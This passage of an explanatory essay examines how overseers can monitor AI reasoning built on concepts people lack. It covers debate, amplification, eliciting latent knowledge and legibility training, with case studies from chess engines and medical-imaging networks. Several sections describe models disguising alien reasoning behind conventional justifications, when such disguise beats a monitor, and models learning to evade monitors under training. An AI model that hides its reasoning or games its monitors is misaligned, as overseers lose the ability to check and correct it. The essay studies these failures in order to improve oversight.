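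The developer could approve alien steps of a kind that has worked well before, instead of refusing them all. Christiano thought that an overseer would have to rely on this sort of track record. But it has the same problem as the case of the disabled alarms, where the record looked perfect because nobody noticed the failures.

The policy of refusal also depends on the monitor recognizing when it doesn't understand the reasoning. Suppose the model had written that coating B "is slightly less stable, but this matters little on a sound base". If "stable" and "sound" referred to the same alien properties as before, the passage would be just as hard to understand, but a monitor would probably think it had understood it and could let it through. The model might have used these words because they were the closest ordinary ones, without intending to disguise anything.

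Refusals could make this worse if they influence training. Schulz warns that penalising a model for incomprehensible reasoning encourages it to hide its thoughts in innocent-looking text, and may limit its abilities to what the monitor can understand. Blocking an action after training does not directly have this effect. But if the company uses the number of refusals to decide which training methods to keep, it will favour models that seem easy to follow, including any whose alien concepts happen to come out in familiar words.

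Before release, a developer has more time but cannot solve the problem by blocking individual answers, because testing is meant to show what the model tends to do. If a third of the test transcripts contain steps that nobody understands, the other two thirds cannot establish that the model is trustworthy. The developer can have specialists study the difficult transcripts for months, which may be enough if people can learn the concepts with long training. If the specialists fail, the developer can refuse the unexplained reasoning only by not releasing the model.

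A less restrictive policy would forbid alien steps only when a mistake would be serious and nobody could check the result in time. The model could then use any reasoning to search for formal proofs, but would have to give an argument people could understand for its choice of bridge coating. This would preserve much of the benefit of alien reasoning, but it would not resolve Christiano's dilemma for decisions where the possible harm and benefit are both large.

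### What faithfulness still secures

A faithful chain of thought still helps a monitor that faces alien reasoning, because it shows which steps the monitor doesn't understand. The monitor can then refuse or investigate those steps. If the model had chosen coating B for unwritten reasons and then written a conventional justification, the monitor would have seen no unfamiliar step to refuse or investigate.

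Faithfulness also makes the readable steps trustworthy. If the model writes that it compared the prices and preferred the cheaper coating, the price influenced its choice. An investigator can also delete the sentence about the quiet base and run the model again. If it now chooses coating A, the quiet base probably mattered, although deleting text can change a model's behaviour for unrelated reasons.

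A faithful record is also useful after the decision. When the first cables crack, engineers can search old chains of thought for other coatings that the model described as leaning on a "quiet base", and inspect those bridges early. They can do this without knowing what the words mean, as long as the model has used them consistently. If someone later works out the concept, they can review decisions that the monitor could not judge at the time.

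But a chain of thought can accurately record bad reasons. A monitor that can follow the steps may be able to judge them, for example by spotting a false assumption about how the coating behaves in the cold. If it cannot follow them, it can tell that the model relied on the base being quiet, but not whether that was a sound reason to trust the coating on a bridge.

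## Translators and assisted overseers as remedies

A developer who cannot judge the model's reason for choosing coating B could train a translator, a model that answers people's questions about what another model knows. The developer could also strengthen the overseer by letting many people, or people and AI assistants, share the work. Neither remedy has to make every step clear, as long as the monitor catches all dangerous reasoning. Schulz suggests that a separate AI system might recover a monitorable chain of thought from an unreadable one.

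### A translator that reports what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the problem of building an honest translator "eliciting latent knowledge". Their main example is a vault that protects a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. To predict well, it presumably has to represent where the diamond is. The translator reads that network's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

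Developers can train the translator on cases that people have labelled, rewarding it when its answer matches the label. Two different kinds of translator would earn this reward. A direct translator finds the part of the network that represents the diamond's location and reports that location. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that belief.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
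|---|---|---|---|
| A thief failed to get in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carried the diamond away | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

Suppose the training set contains 10,000 cases like those in the first two rows. Both translators answer all of them correctly, so they receive the same reward. Their answers differ only when someone uses a photograph, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

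Adding photograph cases to the training set can make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If ten of the 10,000 cases involve a photograph that fooled the people who labelled them, the direct translator disagrees with the labels ten times and scores 99.9%, while the human simulator scores 100%. Developers could stage some thefts and label those correctly, but a simulator could then learn to predict what a well-informed labeller would believe. It would still be wrong about any trick the labellers could not detect.

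Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to favour the direct translator, such as rewarding simplicity or speed. For each, they described a situation in which training could still produce the human simulator. A direct translator has to connect the network's concepts to human ones, and this becomes more complicated the more the concepts differ. The human simulator models what a person would believe, and it need not become more complicated in the same way. Rewarding simplicity is therefore least reliable when the network's concepts are most alien.

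Training might still happen to produce the direct translator. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, distrusts this kind of hope. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 about Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022, which had learned to answer factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this too much.

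An honest translator would be useful even if the model's method had no human explanation. If the engineers asked, "Will coating B crack within ten years?" and the model had worked out that it would, the translator could answer yes, although nobody could follow the reasoning. This is close to what Christiano asks of an overseer.

An honest translator would not have saved the cables in the earlier example, because the model itself wrongly predicted that coating B would last, and the translator would have reported that prediction. A translator also cannot answer a question that has no meaning in human terms. It could report whether a coating will crack, but it could not explain what "quiet" means for a base if no human words express the concept.

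### Putting a network's activations into words

Researchers have built translators of a limited kind. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers already had the correct answers for the training tasks, which included answering questions about instructions the other model had received, classifying texts, and predicting the words around the point where an activation was taken.

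They then tested these oracles on models whose further training had added knowledge or tendencies that did not appear in the input text. For example, one model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. The best oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of four tasks, although their training included no activations from models altered this way.

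*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models used to describe another model's activations could do well on several earlier benchmarks without access to those activations, which is a reason for caution about such results. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information from the describing model rather than from the model under study. A describer that guesses well from context resembles the human simulator, since both give a plausible answer without finding the relevant information inside the network.

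Planting a secret in a model and testing whether the describer can recover it is a better check, because the describer cannot find the secret in the input. But researchers can only plant secrets that people can express. Success with secret words shows that an oracle can recover human concepts a model is not mentioning, but it is little evidence that an oracle could convey a concept people lack.

Another possible check, which does not need known answers, would use one network to describe the activations in words and a second to rebuild them from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations were accurate, the words would have carried most of the information. But the two networks might use those words with their own meanings, as the coating model did with "quiet". If the match were poor, the missing part might be an alien concept or noise, and the score would not show which.

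### Dividing a question among many people

A stronger overseer addresses a broader problem called scalable oversight. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* defines this as giving an AI system good feedback on work that you cannot do, or cannot check, yourself. Its example is a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A person who doesn't understand the science cannot tell whether a revision improved the report.

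In Christiano's proposal, amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, puts them to an AI model and combines its answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with the improved model and can attempt harder questions. HCH, the imagined hierarchy of people who pass parts of a question to each other, is the ideal limit of this process. If every person passes on ten subquestions and the hierarchy has five levels below the top, it contains 111,111 people. The trained model is meant to give roughly the answer that such a hierarchy would give, without needing the people.

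This works well for reasoning that is merely long, such as the proof that would take one person 317 years to read. If ten million people each read 1,000 of its ten billion steps, they finish in 17 minutes. Another 10,000 people can each combine 1,000 of their reports, ten more people can combine the results, and one person can read the final ten reports. The whole check takes about 50 minutes.

Dividing the work helps less with a concept that takes years to learn. Five years of full-time study comes to about 10,000 hours, but 10,000 people who each study for an hour do not gain the same understanding. The hierarchy would need to split the concept into parts that make sense separately. Some concepts may not split this way, and it would be better to teach those to a few specialists, as researchers did when they taught chess grandmasters ideas from a chess program.

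If a method has no human explanation, the hierarchy can still carry it out, as it could with Christiano's matrix rule. But to find out what the rows of the matrix stand for, the people in the hierarchy would have to search through bridging hypotheses, and dividing the search among more people does not guarantee success.

### Debate

Debate reduces how much a person has to read. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* traces the idea to the paper *AI Safety via Debate* by Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the basic version the talk describes, two AI systems each argue for one of two possible answers to a question, and training rewards whichever one convinces a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

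One debater divides the ten-billion-step proof into 1,000 parts, and the other names the part that contains an error. They repeat this twice, each time dividing the part just named, and the judge can read the remaining ten steps in ten seconds. Amplification needed ten million readers for the same proof because nobody knew in advance where to look.

The shortcut therefore depends on a debater who can find the error and a judge who can recognise it at the end. If the last ten steps concerned quiet bases, a judge without that concept could not tell which debater was right. The debaters could argue about whether the coating model's past choices had turned out well, but this would bring back the problem of unnoticed failures.

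### A flaw that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more general problem in 2020, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. It came out of experiments at OpenAI, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours. Barnes, whom he had hired, had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. When she and her colleagues found a dishonest strategy that won, they changed the rules to prevent it and tried again, until they found one they could not prevent.

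In that strategy, the dishonest debater gives a complicated argument with many plausible parts. The conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but neither debater knows where it is. The honest debater can only say that something seems wrong, and the dishonest one can reply that an opponent who really knew of a flaw could point to it.

Suppose, for example, that the debate is about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and that the number is in fact the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To find out which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which could take far longer than the debate. A guess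 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

The judge cannot simply believe every claim that an argument contains a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater could then make that claim about any sound argument. In this example, the judge could settle the question by learning how the test works. If the honest debater's suspicion came from an alien heuristic that people cannot follow, the judge could not check it this way, and the debater, even if right, would sound just like one who was bluffing.

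Irving thinks any method of scalable oversight, including amplification, may run into this problem. An AI may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, even when that evidence is decisive. In an amplified hierarchy, every member might approve their own part of a flawed argument because no part looks wrong by itself.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

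*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

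In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can assign each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. These estimates are reasonable because one of the 1,000 ranges contains a divisor and nobody knows which. The prover cannot identify a range where the estimate is clearly wrong. If a judge combines the estimates as if they were independent, the chance that all 1,000 claims are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The dishonest prover has failed to establish its claim, even though the estimator never found the false step.

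Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. The argument about the ranges is unstable. If every estimate falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all the claims are true falls from 100% to 37%. By contrast, if a conclusion holds when most of 1,000 separate pieces of evidence are sound, and the estimates imply that 600 are, lowering each estimate by 0.1 percentage points reduces the expected number only to 599.

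This protection also prevents some true claims from winning. If the estimator could be at most 99.9% confident in each step, a valid proof of 1,000 steps would also come out at 37%. The prover must also be able to answer its own smaller claims correctly, so the protocol gives no guarantee when a model can correctly identify a claim as true but cannot break down its reasons.

A heuristic that "just works" may be in that position. Its users can cite its track record as evidence, and an argument from a long record can be stable because one mistaken entry hardly changes the total. But, as with the matrix rule, users could not tell from the record what else the heuristic had inferred.

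The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) argues that debate could ensure that training rewards the right behaviour if developers also had good human input, guarantees that the model explores enough alternatives, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Irving, who helped write both this sketch and the paper on prover-estimator debate, still told 80,000 Hours in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

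### How well assisted oversight works so far

Experiments with current models cannot settle whether debate would work for much more capable ones. According to Irving, models become less accurate after only a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Methods that fail today might therefore work with better debaters. Obfuscated arguments might also not appear in experiments because today's models are not yet good enough at constructing them.

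In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps a language model detect subtle sabotage in the code of AI safety research projects, which people are poor at detecting. Hearing a debate gave the judge little or no advantage over working alone. A group of AI agents did somewhat better when each investigated one specific kind of sabotage, but chance could explain the improvement. Their AUROC, which measures how often a sabotaged project receives a higher suspicion score than an honest one, rose by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

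The results of this ongoing work are slightly more encouraging for dividing up a task than for debating it. They provide little evidence about alien reasoning, because the researchers looked for kinds of sabotage they could specify in advance.

Irving describes a mathematical model in which an AI has a "basket of superintelligent heuristics", and asks whether anyone can prove that an oversight method works reliably for such an AI. He says nobody currently can, even in a simplified setting.

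Irving discussed scalable oversight in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about superhuman AI. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by taking turns stating beliefs, each raising a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

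Irving disagrees, but not because he thinks a method already works. He told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies' combination of oversight, monitoring and training for good character could succeed, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Resolution is pursuing several lines of research, including scalable oversight, learning theory and philosophy, because he doesn't know which will succeed. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

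### Rewarding reasoning that people can follow

Developers could try to prevent alien reasoning, instead of translating it, by rewarding reasoning that someone can check. A reward for keeping to one language, like the one DeepSeek used for R1, would not be enough, because a model can express an alien concept in consistent English.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a larger model sometimes for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and sometimes for incorrect ones that fooled it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the solutions meant to help and worse at catching those meant to deceive. Training for legibility also produced less accurate solutions than training only for correct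 answers.

School mathematics always has a human explanation, so the model could become clearer without changing its method. When no explanation exists, it can earn the reward only by using a different method or hiding the one it uses. Suppose an alien method gives the right answer 90% of the time and a familiar one 80%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and reasoning that looks alien loses 0.2, the alien method averages 0.7 points and the familiar one 0.8. Training will favour the familiar method, and the developer will lose ten percentage points of accuracy.

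The calculation changes if the model can use the alien method and write a conventional justification. If the monitor detects the disguise 40% of the time, the average penalty is 0.08 points, so the disguised method earns 0.82 points, more than the familiar one. With this penalty, the familiar method earns more only if the monitor detects more than half of the disguises.

Schulz reports experiments in which models learned to evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. Irving makes a similar point about the board game Go. A program that trains long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to stronger players. In the same way, a model rewarded during training for satisfying a monitor of fixed ability can learn tricks that work only on that monitor.

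Training for legibility is therefore most promising when a familiar method is nearly as good as the alien one. The developer can then use a small penalty, or choose an easily understood method without a penalty. If only the alien method works, rewarding legibility can make the model less capable or less candid, but it cannot produce an explanation that people could understand.

### Whom people trust when only an AI understands

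An AI monitor might follow reasoning that no person can, for example because it learned the same concepts as the model from the same data. Schulz points out that a safety case that relied on such a monitor might be a deference safety case, in which people rely on an AI system's judgment that another system is safe. He ranks this as harder to establish than showing that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that its developers could stop it from causing one, or that it would choose not to. The developers also need evidence that the monitor is competent and honest.

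An older, weaker model may be easier to trust as a monitor because people have studied it longer and it is less able to deceive them, but it may lack the concepts it needs. A copy of the monitored model has those concepts but may share the original's mistakes or aims. If both learned that "quiet" covers coatings whose faults nobody will find, the copy could approve coating B for the same bad reason.

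Developers can test a monitor by planting faults, but only faults that they understand. For other faults, they may be unable to distinguish a monitor whose reports reflect its latent knowledge from one whose reports reflect what people will accept, because the two could have the same record, as the two translators did on the first two rows of the vault table. With an AI monitor, developers still have to elicit latent knowledge, but from the monitor instead of the original model.

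People can rely less on the monitor if they ask it for predictions they can test. Suppose it predicts that coating B will crack at the joints below −20°C. Engineers can cool a coated joint and look for cracks, even if they cannot follow the monitor's reasoning. They then have to trust it only to tell them where to look. But if the fault appears only after nine winters and nobody knows how to reproduce it sooner, they must rely on the monitor's prediction to decide about the bridge.

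## Machines that outdid experts by means the experts could not follow

The coating model is imaginary, but since at least the 1980s real machines have outperformed experts by means the experts could not explain. In several cases people later learned part of what the machine had found. They had sometimes lacked a concept, but sometimes only the time to follow a long calculation or the eyesight to pick out a faint pattern.

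### Chess endings that masters could not explain

An endgame table covers every chess position that can arise when only a few given pieces are left. A computer builds it backwards from the checkmates. It finds every position from which one side can force checkmate on the next move, then every position from which that side can force one of those, and so on until it finds no new ones. The finished table gives the result of each position with best play and how many moves a win takes. A program that looks up its moves in the table plays these positions perfectly without following any plan.

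The tables overturned some old beliefs about chess endings. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, traces one of them, that a queen cannot normally beat two bishops, to 1634. It survived until the 1980s, when Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the ending and found a win that takes 71 moves. His tables also showed that two bishops can beat a knight from nearly any position, an ending chess players had assumed was a draw.

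Experts could accept these results at once, but learning how to win was much harder. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie and the cognitive psychologist Jean Hayes-Michie, describes attempts to learn from the tables. They worked with John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar. In an earlier test, Roycroft had played the ending of rook against knight without error. He then studied two bishops against knight, with unlimited access to the table in the later part of the experiment, and achieved only partial mastery. He divided one winning line into five phases and described the "excruciating slowness and mystery" of the fourth, which lasts more than 20 moves that appear in no textbook.

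Roycroft sent 13 chess masters the 71-move win in the endgame of queen against two bishops and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had put the others off, though they may have had other reasons for not replying.

The three replies, printed without names in the report, differ on whether the win has any structure. One master saw no distinct phases. Another described a simple plan of freeing the white king (10 moves), squeezing the black pieces from each side (33 moves), then driving them towards a corner (28 moves). This plan covers all 71 moves, but a player could not work out from it which move to make at any point.

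The master who wrote the longest reply recognised many well-known short manoeuvres in the line, such as pins and forks, and could say what they achieved. But the master could find no pattern for choosing them in the right order and suspected there was none. People "invent" phases when they translate such play for each other, the master wrote, "but are they really there?" The computer might also have used manoeuvres that the master missed because chess players did not know them.

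The 71-move line resembles alien reasoning in that experts can read every move, in ordinary chess notation, yet could not say how anyone would find the sequence. But the obstacle may simply be length. The same master thought that the best players can hardly foresee more than a tenth of the line. The table fully justifies each move by showing that White can still win in the stated number of moves whatever Black replies. If no shorter justification exists, the ending is like the proof of ten billion steps.

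Larger endgame tables contain much longer wins. Stiller computed six-piece endings, in a space of 7.7 billion positions, and found a win that takes 243 moves. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* calls the play of endgame programs "completely incomprehensible".

### The human window

Michie did not want machines to deliver knowledge in this form. He used the phrase "human window" for the narrow range of programs that a person could both remember and carry out. A program falls outside the window if it calculates too much, like a chess engine that examines millions of lines before each move. It also falls outside if it stores too much, like Thompson's table for the queen against two bishops, which covers about 121 million positions. Reading the table at one entry a second, without sleep, would take nearly four years.

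Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that machine knowledge should consist of rules that both computers and people can interpret. They thought that without such rules it would be dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control or warning of nuclear accidents. They also expected that some fields lacked adequate human concepts, and they hoped machines would invent the missing concepts and teach them to experts.

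Their colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote CIGOL, a program that searches for new concepts that would shorten its rules and prompts the user to name or reject each one. In one session, the user enters two chess positions that are illegal because the kings stand next to each other. CIGOL first proposes a rule that is too general, and the user rejects it. The program then proposes a relation, labeled "p39", that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and the user names it "adjacent".

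This method keeps the program's knowledge understandable by letting a person veto anything that makes no sense to them, but it also prevents CIGOL from using a concept that nobody can name, however useful. Developers impose the same limit on an AI if they refuse whatever a monitor cannot follow. Michie and Hayes-Michie also deliberately chose an easy test for CIGOL: recognising illegal positions with two kings and a rook. They had no comparable rules for the 71-move win.

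### How researchers extracted AlphaZero's concepts

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible lines of play. Unlike an endgame table, the network must have learned general heuristics, because it plays well in positions that never came up in its training.

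Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They began by comparing two versions of AlphaZero, one of which was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so it should score about 61% of the points in games between them. They selected positions in which the two versions chose different moves, since these were more likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

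In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had considered but rated lower. They recorded the network's activations after each move in every line. They then looked for a set of weights, one for each activation in a layer, that gave a higher weighted sum along the preferred line than along the others at every step. For example, if the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in an inferior one, the weights (0, 1, 0) separate the lines by giving totals of 5 and 3. One layer the researchers used had 16,384 activations. To leave out irrelevant information, they used an optimisation procedure that kept the sum of the weights' absolute values as small as possible, which set most of the weights to zero.

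Each set of weights was a candidate concept. Many would have been useless outside a single position, so the researchers tested whether another program could learn from each candidate. They found other positions in which the same weights separated good lines from inferior ones. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

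The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and tried to reconstruct each set of weights from the patterns in each collection. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

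Passing the second test shows that a concept fits the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. The concept may still be familiar to people, since a grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely have the chance to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each worked on three or four of the concepts. They first looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any verbal explanation or indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

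| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but by only 11 puzzles in total. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how far chance could typically shift an average. But with eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation than the published figure suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say it needs a larger sample.

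It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because seeing several surprising solutions may have encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this, but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to the effect. In the experiment with the student program, they dealt with a similar problem by training another student on random positions. A comparable test for people would have been to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts.

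In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the manoeuvre helps White even though it seems to waste time. Later in the line, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White then stands better, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

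Chess players can follow this explanation, and they already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. It was much harder to find what the puzzle shared with others that had the same set of weights. The researchers described the concept as exploiting weaknesses and improving the position of pieces, but said that this might not capture it fully and that the link between two of their examples might not be clear. One grandmaster's score on this concept still rose from none of four to two of four. People may therefore be able to learn a machine's heuristic from examples before anyone can put it into words, much as Ramanujan could recognise a solution without being able to explain how he had found it.

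A monitor with this kind of skill could judge some reasoning that it could not explain to others. But it would not be very reliable if it were only as skilled as the grandmasters became, since they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles. The grandmasters had limited time, though, and might have learned more from longer study or from playing against AlphaZero from these positions.

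The study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn. The researchers looked only for concepts that a simple weighted sum could represent, and kept only those that another program could learn from examples. A heuristic that the network stored in a more complicated way, or that was very hard to teach, would probably not have reached the grandmasters.

Most of what AlphaZero knows may not be foreign to human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. The network had learned to represent these concepts without any human examples, which suggests that some of them are useful to any good player.

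In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the deeper layers contain alien concepts, though, because those layers could also be discarding information the network has already used.

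### Patterns in photographs that people overlook

Image classifiers can use information that people do not notice, whereas in chess people can at least see everything on the board. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that a change to a photograph's pixels too small for a person to see can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Many regarded this as a malfunction.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly until an existing classifier put it in a different class. They then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the new collection was full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. It classified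 63% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

In a stricter version, all the photographs in a class received the same wrong label. Anyone who learned from the visible objects would then have answered wrongly every time. The new classifier still got 44% right, so it must have learned from the slight alterations. Those alterations therefore contained patterns that help to predict what is in a photograph.

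Later work showed that people are somewhat sensitive to these patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version the researchers had altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither version looked like a cat.

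The experiments show that people can miss useful patterns, but not that they would fail to understand those patterns after a clear explanation. A missed pattern may be an ordinary texture that is too faint to notice, and a computer could make it visible by increasing the contrast. The classifiers were also no better than people at recognising animals.

### Sex in the retina and race in the X-ray

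Medical images provide clearer cases of networks doing what experts could not. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 280,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph.

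Within five years, researchers had found some of the cues. Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network to recognise sex and studied images that highlighted what it relied on. From these images, they identified 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine appeared in a separate set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in another set. In men's eyes, for example, the network of blood vessels was longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

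The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than a group of people with no medical expertise. Afterwards they did much better. Some of the heuristic, which had seemed inexplicable in 2018, consisted of features that people could see once someone pointed them out.

The work also shows why people should not accept the first plausible translation. Nine of the 14 ideas that came from looking at the network's visualisations failed one of the two later tests. The five that passed both are real differences between the eyes in these photographs, but the network may not have used all of them, and it may also have used something else.

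Researchers have made less progress in explaining how networks predict race. Gichoya and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUROC scores between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Radiologists could not do this. The researchers tested several explanations, including body mass index, differences in disease and breast density, but none of these predicted race nearly as well. The networks could still predict race after the researchers degraded the images or removed much of their detail.

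The networks may recognize race partly from the x-ray equipment and how staff use it. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that changing the field of view and the contrast processing affected the networks' predictions. These cues are easy to explain and unrelated to a patient's anatomy. But they do not account for everything the networks can do, and researchers have not turned the rest into instructions a radiologist could follow.

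A network that can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray can also use it when making a diagnosis. If the network misses disease more often in one group, a doctor looking at the same X-rays cannot see that race has influenced the result. People can still detect the problem by comparing error rates between groups, if they know which groups to compare.

### From untranslated to untranslatable

In 2018, no one had yet translated the retinal network's heuristic. By 2023, researchers had translated part of it, using a new network and several collections of photographs, after many false leads. The heuristic was therefore never fully alien, though it had seemed mysterious to eye doctors.

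AlphaZero's concepts also took a lot of work to translate, and the translation was less complete. The grandmasters apparently learned to use some of them, but neither they nor the researchers could state exactly what they had learned. People have seriously tried to translate the order of moves in the 71-move win and the remaining X-ray cues to race, but have not succeeded. Even so, none of these examples clearly reaches the most severe of the four grades of untranslatability, in which no human explanation exists. The chess win may only be too long for people to follow, and the X-ray cues may be as easy to see as the darker area around the optic disc once someone finds them.

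These systems show that machines can have useful heuristics that experts lack, but none of them wrote a chain of thought, so they don't show that a reasoning model would write such heuristics down. Unlike AI-found mathematical proofs, which people can read, a network's judgment of a retinal photograph comes with no argument. A language model with a similar skill might also write down only its conclusion, like the model that wrote that a knight move looked stronger.

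## What the reasoning of language models looks like so far

A language model that reasons in text leaves much more evidence than a network that only labels X-rays, because researchers can read what it wrote and look for steps that no expert can follow. But a baffling passage often has a more ordinary cause than an alien concept. The model may be using odd words for familiar ideas, or words that don't affect its answer. It may also have found the answer by latent reasoning, in its activations, and written down very little of that reasoning. Four simple experiments help tell these causes apart.

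| Cause | Explain the text in plain words | Reword the text | Delete the text | Make the model answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic drift | Readers can follow it | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Meaningless text | There is nothing to explain | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds or falls a little | Depends on the rest of the text |
| Latent reasoning | Readers follow it but learn little about the answer | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
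| Alien concepts | Experts still cannot follow it | Accuracy falls if the new wording loses the concept | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

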